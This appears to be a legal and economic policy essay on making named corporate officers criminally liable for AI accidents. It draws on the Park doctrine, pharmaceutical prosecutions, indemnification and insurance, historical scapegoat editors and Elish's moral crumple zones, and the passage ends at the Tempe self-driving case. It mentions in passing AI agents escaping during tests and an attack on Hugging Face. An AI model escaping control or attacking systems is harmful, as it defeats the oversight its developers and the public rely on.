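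John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. Late the next year its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse. Park consulted the company's legal vice-president, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March 1972, conditions had improved, but there was still contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, arguing that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

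In 1975 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Chief Justice Burger explained that a prosecutor has enough for a conviction after showing that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. Officers must look for violations and set up measures to prevent them. Because the law does not demand the impossible, an officer can plead that he was powerless. He must produce some evidence of this, but the government still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The 1970 letter weakened Park's defense, because largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities and he had reason to know that his system was failing. Justice Stewart, dissenting with two others, accepted most of this as a rule about negligence. He objected that the trial judge had in effect told the jurors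 to convict Park if they thought he was responsible, without explaining what "responsible" meant.

The defence has proved hard to use. Some lower courts allow it to officers who took "extraordinary care", but Gurney and colleagues, who defend drug companies, knew of no published case where this had worked. They think a sales executive is probably safe when the laboratory makes the mistake, and that a second-tier executive has an arguable defence if a superior overruled their attempt to prevent the problem. A chief executive has almost no defence because they have authority over nearly everything.

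A court could not simply apply the doctrine to the head of testing. The doctrine depends on the underlying statute, and few federal statutes expose officers in this way, so legislators would have to write a similar offence for AI. The prosecutor would then have to show that the developer had broken the law and that the officer had authority over the test. It would be no defence that nobody predicted the attack, because the officer might still have been able to prevent it. Requiring the monitoring would probably have prevented it. If the developer had used every known safeguard and the agents had still escaped, the officer could argue much more strongly that prevention was impossible. But a prosecutor could always reply that the officer should have cancelled the test, because a model can't do harm if nobody runs it.

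An officer under this threat would run fewer dangerous tests and check what subordinates said about the rest. A less scrupulous officer would arrange for somebody else to hold the authority. Such a figurehead should in principle be able to plead powerlessness, but Gurney and colleagues report that courts ask whether an officer had authority, not whether they used it. A figurehead whose job description grants authority would therefore need records showing that their budget requests were refused and their objections overruled. Those records would identify who made these decisions, which gives the people with real power a reason to take the figurehead's objections seriously.

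### Whom prosecutors actually charge

Prosecutors have seldom used the doctrine against the drug and device industries. *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers* (Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim, 2022) drew on court records, press releases and legal literature and found that prosecutors had charged 13 executives from six companies under it since 2000. Eleven pleaded guilty and juries convicted the other two. Of the 16 largest drug-company settlements between 2000 and 2015 that involved violations of food and drug law, only one also led to a conviction of executives under the doctrine.

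That search left out food companies and threats that never reached a court file. Fleder (2013), in *The Prosecution of Gary D. Osborn*, refers to hundreds of prosecutions under the doctrine overall. Osborn owned a pharmacy whose wrongly dosed painkiller killed three patients. His case matches none that Daval and colleagues describe, so their count may be slightly low. Even so, it is very small for an industry of that size.

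In 10 of the 13 cases, the government alleged that the executives it charged were personally involved, although it did not need to prove this. The best-known example is Synthes, which sold bone cement. From 2002 to 2004, its subsidiary ran unauthorised trials of the cement in spinal surgery, although the label warned against this use and early studies had shown that the cement could cause blood clots. The company stopped marketing the cement for this use only after a third patient had died on the operating table, and then made false statements to the FDA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011).

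Four Synthes executives each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour. Michael Huggins and Thomas Higgins were each sentenced to nine months in prison, and John Walsh to five. Richard Bohner was sentenced to eight, according to Fierce Biotech's *Final Synthes exec sentenced in Norian case*. Each also had to pay $100,000, and the government later barred all four from federal health programmes (Gaffney, 2012, *Four Former Executives Barred from Federal Programs for Unauthorized Human Testing*). The judge treated them as more than men who had merely been in charge, finding that Higgins had "personally participated" in the scheme, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge reaffirms 9 month sentence of Synthes executive* (2011).

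Prosecutors often use the doctrine as a fallback when they suspect an officer knew of a violation but would struggle to prove it. A jury convicted two executives of Acclarent, which made a sinus device, of ten misdemeanours but acquitted them of every felony. Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company's eggs gave thousands of people salmonella, each received three months in prison. An appeal court upheld their sentences in 2016, emphasising that they had ignored positive salmonella tests.

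The three Purdue Pharma executives who pleaded guilty in 2007 over the marketing of OxyContin are the clearest exception. Prosecutors did not allege that the executives knew of the violations. All three avoided prison, but they paid $34.5 million between them and lost access to federal health programmes. Osborn's prosecutors did not allege that Osborn knew of any violations either. They asked for a prison sentence, but the judge imposed only a small financial penalty.

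Daval and colleagues conclude that the threat deters too little, because drug companies kept breaking the law. Their suspicion is reasonable, but they had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much worse companies would have behaved without the doctrine.

### Whether it is fair

Justice Murphy, dissenting in Dotterweich's case, argued that guilt is personal and that nothing showed Dotterweich had known of the shipment. Wasserstein and Ellison make a similar point in *No Walk in the Park* (2022), a reply to Daval and colleagues. They accept punishing a company that lacks the staff and systems to keep its products safe, but object to prosecuting people who were neither involved nor aware. They consider it critical that prosecutors choose cases carefully because the statute gives them so much power. Bentivoglio and colleagues argue that having to trust in this restraint is little comfort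 to executives, and want the Justice Department to publish standards for such cases. Gurney and colleagues add that, for many executives, the announcement of charges causes most of the harm.

The usual reply, from Burger's opinion in Park's case, is that people who voluntarily take authority over products that affect public health accept a demanding standard of care with the job. This is convincing for Park. He knew that the law required clean warehouses, the ways to keep rats out were well known, and he could change the system when it failed. His $250 fine was also mild.

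The argument that officers accept the risk of conviction along with the power of the job is less convincing for an AI developer. The head of testing would be accepting a risk that nobody can yet measure, with precautions that may not work. If the job gives them only a title, they take the blame without the power that is supposed to justify it. And if careful people refuse the job because of the risk, a careless person may take it. The founder or chief executive has much less reason to complain, because they choose how fast the company moves and what it spends on safety, and usually profit most from the result.

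Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about strict criminal liability for individuals. They would keep it as a last resort for unusually dangerous activities, and find it easier to defend when the penalty is a fine. In 2019 they did not think AI qualified, partly because no high-profile Hard AI Crime had happened. The attack on Hugging Face weakens that argument, though OpenAI's missing safeguards make it look more like ordinary carelessness than a crime without a culprit. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, expects most harm from AI to be traceable to failures in design, testing or supervision, in which case a negligence rule would reach most of the people worth punishing. He also suggests that in the long term AI may push the law towards holding companies responsible, with managers' personal fault mattering only marginally.

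A legislature could reasonably impose modest fines without proof of fault and reserve prison for officers who were at least negligent. This would lose little of the doctrine's current deterrence because, according to the courts, the executives imprisoned in the Synthes and DeCoster cases had all known about the danger or ignored warnings of it. Prosecutors seeking prison sentences would have a harder job, since they would have to prove negligence using records that the developer holds.

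## Working out whether the threat reaches the people who decide

A court's power to convict an officer makes a developer safer only if it changes somebody's decision. It may fail to do so if the chance of conviction is too small to worry about or the company covers the officer's loss. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how the law should divide liability between a company and its employees, and their models help show when threatening an individual works.

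### An invented developer

In this invented example, an AI developer is considering a safeguard that costs $20m a year. It would cut the yearly chance from 4% to 1% of an accident that does $2bn of harm. Expected harm would fall from $80m a year to $20m, so society would save $60m a year at a cost of $20m.

The company saves much less. After an accident, a court convicts it 25% of the time and fines it $400m, so each accident costs it $100m in fines on average. Its expected fines are $4m a year without the safeguard and $1m with it. A company that looked only at these figures would not spend $20m to save $3m.

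Suppose a new law makes the company name a person responsible for safety, and the company appoints a figurehead who has no say over the budget. After an accident, a court would convict this person 25% of the time too, and the figurehead thinks a conviction would be as bad as losing $10m. Without the safeguard, the chance of conviction in any year is 1%, so the figurehead wants about $100,000 a year in extra pay. With the safeguard, $25,000 would be enough. Buying the safeguard would now save the company another $75,000 a year, which is too little to change a $20m decision, so the company pays the $100,000 and carries on as before.

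The example ignores damages, customers, regulators and conscience, any of which might persuade a real developer to buy the safeguard. But a developer faces those pressures whether or not the law holds a named person responsible, so they don't make the figurehead more useful.

### When it makes no difference whom the law punishes

The figurehead has so little effect because the company can adjust pay. The law professor Kornhauser (1982), in *An Economic Analysis of the Choice Between Enterprise and Personal Liability*, compared making only the employee pay for an accident with making only the employer pay, and worked out when the two rules lead to the same amount of care. According to Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, the choice is unlikely to matter much if the employee can pay any judgment in full and the two sides can cheaply agree on who will bear the cost.

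Suppose both conditions hold. If the law makes the employee liable, the employer can agree to pay. If the law makes the employer liable, the contract can require the employee to repay it. The total cost to the two of them is the same under either rule, so they would settle on the same arrangement. Sykes also explained that the company usually ends up with the risk because an employee with modest savings fears a large loss, while a company can spread it over many shareholders, most of whom own shares in other companies too.

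Both conditions often fail. Hardly any employee could pay for a $2bn accident, and a company can exploit this if the law holds only the employee liable. If the employee had $1m, the victims would not receive the other $1.999bn, and the company would be more profitable because it never had to pay them. An AI law that named a person and exempted the company would give AI developers the same opportunity. Bargaining also takes time and money, so it may not be worth negotiating who would pay for a very unlikely accident. Whoever the law first made liable then bears the cost. Sykes adds that employers very rarely use their right to recover damages from their staff.

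Kornhauser concluded that making the enterprise liable produces more care in the private sector. He and Sykes were analysing damages, which one person can pay on another's behalf, so their reasoning applies less well to a ban from office or a prison sentence.

### When the company cannot control its own staff

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked whether the state should punish the employees of a company that already pays for all the harm it does. They concluded that it sometimes should, because a company has only weak penalties for its staff. Employees it dismisses can find other jobs, and if it sues them, it can recover no more than they own.

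Their numerical example uses the same accident risks as the invented developer. An employee can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, which requires effort equivalent to $2,000 for the employee. The company wants the employee to take care because that would save it $15,000 in expected damages, but it can't see whether the employee does. The worst it can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. A three-point cut in the risk of losing that pay is worth less than $1,000 to the employee, so the employee doesn't take care.

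Now the state adds a $100,000 fine for the employee. Taking care becomes worth $4,000 to the employee, so the employee takes care. The company has to raise wages by about $1,000 to make up for the risk of the fine, but it is still better off, because fewer accidents cut its total cost per employee from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would lower the company's damages by the amount of the fine, because the company already pays for the fine through wages.

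This argument would apply if an AI developer wanted every test monitored and an engineer switched the monitoring off to meet a deadline. It doesn't apply to the invented developer, which skips the safeguard to save money. Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the company pays for all the harm, whereas the invented developer pays on average a twentieth of it. OpenAI's tests in July 2026 fit their model badly too, because the company's practice was to run them without the usual protections.

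Polinsky and Shavell would punish employees only for negligence, while keeping the company liable whether or not anyone was at fault. Employees have a stronger reason to meet a standard of care if meeting it protects them from punishment than if the state punishes them after any accident. If everybody meets the standard, the state never has to carry out the threat. But courts make mistakes, and an employee who fears being wrongly found negligent may take excessive precautions or avoid worthwhile work. Mistakes are more likely where nobody has settled what proper care involves, as with tests of AI agents.

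Later work strengthens the case for punishing both the company and individuals. Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, argues that deterring corporate crime generally requires criminal liability for both, but differs from the earlier models on how to design the company's liability. Arlen and Kornhauser, in *Deterring Corporate Crime*, add that law can deter people by expressing social condemnation, and that punishing the company is vital to this effect. An officer who would be ashamed of a conviction may care about it far more than a calculation based on pay suggests, though the same officer might be ashamed of causing the accident even without a conviction.

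### When blaming a person protects the company

A figurehead can leave a company with less reason to be careful than it had before the law. Suppose that having somebody to blame cuts the invented company's own risk of conviction after an accident from 25% to 15%. Its expected fines fall to $2.4m a year without the safeguard and $0.6m with it, so the safeguard now saves it only $1.8m a year in fines. Even after paying the figurehead $100,000, the company is $1.5m a year better off than before the law.

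The size of that reduction is made up, but US prosecutors have given companies a reason to identify culprits. Under the Yates memo of 2015, a company could get credit for cooperating only if it handed over all the relevant facts about the individuals involved (Business Law Today, 2016). The memo also told prosecutors not to agree to settlements that protected individual officers. It was meant to expose guilty people, and it might do so if the facts led prosecutors to whoever had refused to pay for the safeguard, but a company with a figurehead could try to direct them to the figurehead instead.

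A developer that tests for dangers can create evidence against itself, and so can any company that monitors its staff. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) is the classic source for this argument, and *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) summarises it. Monitoring prevents some offences, which lowers the company's expected penalties, but it also makes the company more likely to be convicted of those that still occur. If conviction becomes much more likely, a company may do too little monitoring or none.

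The invented developer shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the safeguard keeps detailed records that make the company's conviction certain after any accident. With the safeguard, the company faces a 1% chance each year of a $400m fine, an expected cost of $4m a year. Without it, the expected cost is also $4m. The fine therefore gives the company no reason to buy the safeguard, even though it would prevent three-quarters of the accidents.

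Raising the fine doesn't help here, because it raises both sides of the calculation equally. Hamdani and Klement argue that very large penalties may even make things worse, because the threat of being put out of business can discourage professional firms from monitoring for misconduct.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) describes several ways a legislature could respond. Courts could refuse to use a company's own monitoring records against it, or reduce its fine to cancel out the extra risk that monitoring created. The law could also penalise a company separately for failing to monitor. An advantage of this last approach is that staff would believe a company's threat to investigate them, because the company would have something to lose by not doing so.

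In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of damages to discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their models. He finds this especially disturbing because society depends on developers to discover those risks. He concludes that regulators or neutral experts should check, before harm occurs, that developers are investigating properly.

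Naming a person might help or hurt, depending on the offence. An officer who can be punished for failing to monitor has a personal reason to do it, even if the company would prefer not to know. The officer loses that reason if the offence requires proof that they knew about the problem.

### A veto and a signature

Suppose the invented developer replaces its figurehead with an officer who can refuse to run any test without the safeguard, and who thinks a conviction would be as bad as losing $10m. Insisting on the safeguard cuts the officer's yearly chance of conviction from 1% to 0.25%, which is worth $75,000 to the officer. But the chief executive doesn't want to spend $20m on the safeguard. If insisting would cost the officer a $100,000 bonus, a purely self-interested officer would give in.

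A real officer may be more frightened than this, because most people dislike a small chance of disaster more than the average loss would suggest. Polinsky and Shavell accept that such people take more care. Still, a 1% yearly risk would outweigh pressure from the boss only if the officer were extremely cautious or already favoured the safeguard.

Certification works better in the example. Suppose the law makes the officer sign a yearly statement that the safeguard is running, and inspectors catch 30% of false statements. If being caught leads to the same $10m loss, lying costs the officer an expected $3m a year, 40 times what the officer gained by using the veto. The penalty for each conviction is the same, but the officer is more likely to face it, because an inspector can compare the statement with the company's records at any time, even if there has been no accident.

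The threat depends heavily on how many false statements inspectors catch. If they caught only 1%, signing one would cost the officer $100,000 in expectation, which a decent bonus would cover. If the offence required knowledge, it would also make sense for a company to look for a signatory who knew too little to realise that the statement was false.

Another weakness is that the company could pay the officer to sign falsely. Skipping the safeguard saves it $20m and adds about $3m in fines, so it could give the officer $3m and still come out $14m ahead. But somebody would have to propose this to the officer, who could report it, and the proposal would itself probably be a crime. By contrast, the company can pay an extra $100,000 for a risky job without asking anybody to lie.

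Whether the threat reaches the person who decides depends a great deal on who signs. Suppose the founder owns a tenth of the company and decides its budget. Through those shares, the safeguard costs the founder $2m a year and saves $300,000 in fines, a net cost of $1.7m. If the founder only risked conviction after an accident, being convicted would have to feel as bad as losing about $227m to make the safeguard worth buying. If the founder had to sign the yearly statement, a conviction that felt as bad as losing $10m would be enough, because the expected loss from lying would be $3m, more than the safeguard's net cost.

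### How the company pays the loss back

A company can compensate an officer for the risk in advance, through higher pay, or after the event, through indemnification, which means paying the officer's legal costs, fines or damages. Higher pay does not change the officer's incentive to insist on the safeguard. An officer who receives an extra $100,000 a year still loses $10m if convicted, so still gains $75,000 from insisting. If the company instead indemnified the officer for the whole loss, the officer would gain nothing from insisting.

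Money can't fully make up for the damage a conviction does to a person's name and career. But a company can reduce that damage with generous severance pay, a consulting contract or an introduction to a friendly employer. If such help cut the officer's loss from $10m to $4m, the gain from using the veto would fall to $30,000 and the expected cost of a false signature to $1.2m. Lawmakers would struggle to forbid help that rests on an unwritten understanding. A ban from office limits how much a company can help, because it rules out the jobs the officer would most like to have next.

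US law allows companies to indemnify their officers fairly freely. Woodruff Sawyer notes that Delaware, where most American companies are incorporated, permits it. Under the Delaware rule quoted in Zuckerman Spaeder's *Aleynikov v Goldman and Indemnification*, the person must have acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, must have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. California requires employers to cover losses employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs.

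This condition makes some kinds of personal liability much easier to pass back to the company than others. The economists Mullin and Snyder point out in *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?* (2009) that, under state laws, a conviction does not by itself create a presumption of bad faith. An officer convicted without proof of knowledge, as John Park was over the rats in his company's warehouse, could therefore probably ask the company to pay. An officer who knowingly signed a false statement would find it much harder to show good faith. So companies can most easily absorb the financial penalties for the offences that are easiest to prove.

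The US statute against bribing foreign officials forbids companies to pay their officers' fines, directly or indirectly, but does not mention defence costs, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2010). A company can therefore pay for excellent lawyers, which lowers the officer's chance of conviction. In 2003 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, complained that paying officers' penalties "just isn't good public policy", and several of the agency's settlements around that time barred defendants from seeking reimbursement.

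Mullin and Snyder argue that banning indemnification is usually a mistake. In their model, unlike Polinsky and Shavell's, the crime benefits the company, and the employee commits it only because the company makes it worthwhile. This is much closer to the case of a developer that skips a safeguard to save money. Courts in the model sometimes convict the innocent, so even employees of honest companies run a risk. If the company can't cover that risk, it has to offer cautious employees considerably more pay. Mullin and Snyder show that this extra expense burdens honest companies relatively more than guilty ones. A bigger fine on the company deters crime at less cost, because it only moves money from the company to the state.

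One good reason to ban companies from paying their employees' penalties is that a ban helps prosecutors win an employee's help against the company. A prosecutor can offer to reduce the employee's penalty in exchange for evidence, but the offer is worthless if the company has promised to pay the whole penalty. Even a small penalty can be enough to win cooperation if the prosecutor offers to waive it and the company cannot reimburse it.

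This could make a figurehead useful as a witness. Suppose the invented developer's figurehead has emails in which the chief executive refused to pay for the safeguard, and handing them over makes the company's conviction certain. The safeguard would then save the company $12m a year in fines instead of $3m. That is still less than the $20m a year it costs, but a fine of about $670m would be enough to make the company buy it, compared with about $2.7bn at a 25% chance of conviction.

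Mullin and Snyder treat the company as a single decision-maker with unlimited money, but they acknowledge that directors may arrange more generous protection for themselves than shareholders would like. This objection is serious for an AI developer whose founder controls the board, because the founder could use the other shareholders' money to remove a threat aimed at the founder. Banning such protection only for senior executives would deal with this without exposing junior staff.

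### Insurance, and insurers' retreat from AI

Companies also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which pays claims against their managers for things like mismanagement or misleading investors. A 2002 survey found that 98% of US companies with more than 500 shareholders had it. State laws don't allow it to cover wilful crimes, but Mullin and Snyder cite an argument that managers are often covered in practice, because many offences require little proof of intent.

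Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. According to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, the insurer Berkley introduced what it called an "absolute" exclusion in 2025. In policies for directors and officers, professional mistakes and people who manage benefit plans, it removes cover for any claim arising from the "use, deployment, or development" of AI. Policyholder Pulse adds that it also applies to a company's statements about AI, alleged breaches of AI laws, and demands that the company investigate AI risks. An AI developer would lose nearly all of its cover under this wording, whereas a bank that uses a chatbot would lose part of it.

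Rough Notes reports that AIG, Chubb, Great American and QBE have also developed wording that restricts AI claims. In August, Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI risks more widely. The law firm Fenwick warns that companies may lose cover through small changes to definitions, without any conspicuous exclusion. The exclusions are not yet universal. Buchalter's *Are You Covered for the Risk?* (2026) still described some of them as proposals in June, and Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) advises customers to negotiate them. In October, Snape's *IPO hopefuls face a tougher test of AI claims and D&O limits* (2026) reported a broker's advice that companies planning to list their shares have their cover assessed well in advance. Other insurers, including Munich Re,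 sell policies designed for AI.

An AI exclusion does not stop the company from paying its officer directly. It matters most when the company has no money, which is quite likely after a very large accident. An officer of a bankrupt developer might then have to pay lawyers and damages out of personal savings. This could make an officer with real power more careful. A figurehead would be just as exposed but could only ask for more pay or resign.

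Excluding AI from insurance may also reduce safety. Mullin and Snyder mention that an insurer may act as an extra monitor of the company, since it wants to pay only for acts done in good faith. An insurer would have a reason to ask an AI developer which tests it monitored only if the policy covered AI.

### Why prison is harder to pass back

A company can pay an officer's fine, but the officer has to serve any prison sentence personally. The company can offer higher pay in advance for taking that risk, and somebody may accept. That officer would still much rather stay out of prison, so the threat continues to affect their decisions after they sign the contract.

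Economists recommend prison mainly where fines can't be made large enough. Polinsky and Shavell note that the state can't collect more than a person's present and future assets, so a fine that ought to be $50m may in practice be $2m. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) treat prison as a second-best option for cases where an employee's limited wealth or a legal cap makes fines too weak. They call it second-best because society pays for the cell and loses the prisoner's work, whereas a fine costs it very little. Polinsky and Shavell would therefore imprison only the negligent, so that people take care and the state rarely has to jail anyone.

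The threat of prison also makes fines easier to collect. Polinsky and Shavell note that somebody who loses a civil case can hide assets, but a person facing jail for not paying a criminal fine may borrow from friends and relatives to pay it.

The chance of prison still matters as much as the length of the sentence. Suppose the invented developer's officer considers a prison term as bad as losing $100m. If every conviction led to prison, insisting on the safeguard would be worth $750,000 a year to the officer, which could well outweigh a bonus. If only one conviction in ten led to prison and the rest had little effect on the officer, that would fall back to $75,000. US courts have imprisoned few executives under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, so the lower figure is probably more realistic for an offence modelled on it.

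### Accidents larger than the company

If the invented developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, whoever was at fault, the safeguard would save it $60m a year, and it would buy the safeguard even if no named officer were liable. This is a good reason to fix the company's liability first, but it works only if the company can pay. With assets of $500m, it could lose at most $500m in an accident, so the safeguard would save it only $15m a year. It would need assets of about $670m before the $20m was worth spending. A company with less would save money by going without the safeguard and leaving others to bear the losses it couldn't pay for.

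AI developers are worth far more than this, but the harm that some people fear from AI is also far larger. A developer's market value depends mostly on the profits investors expect, and a disaster would destroy much of that value just when victims sought compensation. Once the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay, its owners lose no more from an accident ten times as bad.

Personal penalties can help here. *Targeting Employees for Corporate Crime and Forbidding Their Indemnification* (Mullin and Snyder, 2005) models a company whose only assets are its gains from the crime. If guilty companies are very likely to escape conviction, no penalty works, because the company can pay the employee enough out of the gains it expects to keep. If conviction is very likely, seizing everything the company has is enough. Between these extremes, the state needs to punish the employee as well,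 because the company can afford to pay an employee to break the law but can't also afford to cover the employee's personal risk. The state doesn't have to forbid indemnification, since a company that has lost everything can't indemnify anyone.

This model assumes that the employee has something to lose besides the pay from the job, such as savings or liberty. It also assumes that the employee carries out the act, so it doesn't support punishing a figurehead who had no part in it. If a founder's fortune is mostly company shares, the company's bankruptcy takes nearly all of it, so a further fine adds little, but prison would still be a threat.

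The same reasoning applies to a developer that is running out of money and hopes its next model will save it. Kraakman's survey describes research on senior managers who commit fraud to protect their own jobs when the company is close to failing. The threat of a penalty against the company has little effect on them, because they expect it to fail anyway. A founder in that position has a strong reason to release an unsafe model, and may be the person a personal penalty would influence most.

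## Checking whether the named person has any power

A personal penalty can influence a founder who is about to release an unsafe model, because the founder has the power to stop the release. If the penalty falls on someone without that power, it mostly gives the company a person to blame. Legislators can't assume that a company will name someone who has it, because organisations have been naming people who don't since at least the 1820s.

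### The editors who sat in jail

In July 1828 France adopted a law as a substitute for state censorship of newspapers. Several people often published a newspaper together as a company, so the law required each company to name one or more of its representatives as responsible managers, who had to supervise the editing and sign a copy of every issue for the authorities. Gerland's 1889 article on the criminal liability of editors, *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs*, describes the result as private censorship, with punishment for a censor who let something through. Responsible managers were liable even if they had been ill or away when the offending issue went to press. They were also liable if they were straw men who couldn't tell a criminal article from a lawful one, and Gerland calls such managers a kind of scapegoat.

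German states copied the idea, beginning with Baden in 1831, and the Imperial Press Law of 1874 applied a version of it across the German Empire. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Imperial Press Law*, this was one of the most important liberalising laws of the Bismarck era because it prohibited censorship. But it also required every newspaper to print the name of a responsible editor, and the courts had to punish that person as the culprit for any criminal article unless special circumstances ruled this out. An editor who escaped that charge could still go to prison for up to a year for negligence. Editors often served time for insulting the monarch.

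The law did not require the responsible editor to edit anything. Gerland explains that editors were liable simply because the paper had named them, and that the name could change with every issue. Papers that expected prosecution, many of them socialist, took advantage of this by appointing a *Sitzredakteur*, or sitting editor, whose main duty was to serve the jail sentences while the people who ran the paper decided what to print. When a sitting editor was jailed, the paper could name someone else and keep publishing.

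Legislators foresaw some abuse and made it an offence to name somebody falsely, or to name a person who entirely lacked the mental capacity for the job. But neither ban easily covered a sitting editor of sound mind who had agreed to take the liability. The highest German court also refused to excuse editors who could not understand an article or read its language, and said that the liability existed for exactly such cases.

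Gerland thought the law was right. He complained that editors often claimed not to have read an article, and that some deliberately avoided reading a risky one so that they could say so truthfully. Under a strict rule, they gained nothing by not reading it. He answered the objection that nobody could read the whole of a large newspaper by saying that the paper could name several editors, each responsible for one part, which the law allowed. A large AI developer could sensibly do the same, provided each person controls the part they answer for.

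Belgium's 1831 constitution held only one person responsible for each press offence, so printers and publishers could escape punishment by naming the person before them in the chain, however guilty they were themselves. An AI law that punished only the named officer would let a developer's other managers escape punishment in the same way.

Nobody seems to have counted how many responsible editors were sitting editors, so it is hard to judge how well the German law worked overall. It may well have frightened editors who did their own editing. It had much less effect on a paper that could accept jail terms as a routine part of publishing.

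### The vice-president responsible for going to jail

The American drug industry had a similar arrangement a century later. *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Braithwaite, 1984) drew on interviews with 131 drug executives in the United States, Britain, Australia, Mexico and Guatemala. Lexchin, who writes about the conduct of drug companies, recounts that two of the Americans held the title "vice-president responsible for going to jail".

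The job title makes sense given the responsible corporate officer doctrine, under which John Park lost his case in 1975. A company could respond by drawing its lines of responsibility so that they ended at a vice-president. By Braithwaite's account, someone who had done the job faithfully for a while could expect a sideways move to a safer vice-presidency.

Senior management kept control of the decisions while the vice-president took the risk in return for a promotion and a comfortable later job. The hypothetical developer that pays its figurehead an extra $100,000 a year has a similar arrangement, with money instead of a promotion. The case also suggests a weakness in Abbott and Sarch's proposal to protect junior staff by requiring the named person to be an executive. Both of these people were executives, and on paper they were probably well qualified to answer for the company.

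Two people out of 131 are too few to show how common the practice was. The title was presumably at least partly a joke, though only people who recognise the arrangement would find it funny.

Braithwaite came to favour a very different approach, which he developed with the Australian legal scholar Brent Fisse. In *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment* (2022), he holds that everyone responsible for a corporate crime should answer for it, including the company, the division involved, the board, individual executives and outsiders such as auditors. Most would answer without being punished, for example by repairing the harm. He argues that there is little evidence that punishing companies deters them, and much better evidence for detecting offences and responding with a mix of measures.

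Braithwaite also credits Fisse with the idea of reactive fault, which means judging a company partly by what it does after discovering an offence. Under this approach, it would count against a company if its only response was to appoint another vice-president. Outsiders can also check a company's response more easily than what it was thinking beforehand.

### The person nearest the machine

Sometimes nobody chooses a scapegoat in advance, and whoever was operating the equipment gets the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of a highly automated system takes the blame despite hardly controlling the system, and the technology keeps its reputation.

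Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed that they were closed.

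The operators faced many alarms and had no direct reading of how much cooling water was left. They wrongly concluded that there was too much and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

The plant's managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to deal with the clogged pipe, though it had been causing trouble for weeks. They had also directed workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later found systemic problems at the plant, but it too said that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

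The second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down, and the plane stalled. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. When the nose was very high, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. It started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

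French investigators listed several causes of the crash, including the sensors, the system's feedback, and the crew's training and responses. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that this type of sensor could ice up and had begun replacing it, but the plane that crashed still had the old ones. Air France replaced them on its other long-haul Airbuses soon afterwards. The threat of blame could not have improved the pilots' decisions, since they were trying to save their own lives.

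Part of Elish's explanation is how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the human pilot a specified amount of time to take over. But research on human performance has found that people are bad at suddenly taking over from a machine they have been passively watching, and that their skills decline when the machine does most of the work. If the handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can be found to have failed. US aviation rules also call the pilot in command the "final authority" over the aircraft, but this wording dates from before computers did most of the flying and doesn't give the pilot any more control.

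A developer could use a human reviewer in the same way. It could certify an AI agent as safe because an employee can approve or stop every action, even though the agent takes far more actions than anyone could read. The certification might be accurate, and the reviewer would be to blame for anything that went wrong.

Elish points out some of the idea's limits herself. She sets aside legal liability and writes about how the public assigns blame. The operators and pilots did make serious mistakes. In one of her own examples, the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation-therapy machine gave massive overdoses to patients in at least six accidents. The operators couldn't see the fault, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer's software by the time they became public, nearly two years after the first. Elish expects blame to fall on the operator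 mainly when an accident gets publicity before anyone has had time to investigate, and when the operator seemed able to prevent it. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how often it happens.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The criminal case over a death in Tempe, Arizona, tests Elish's idea. On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed her looking down shortly before the impact. Within days, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that she would not rule out charges against the driver.

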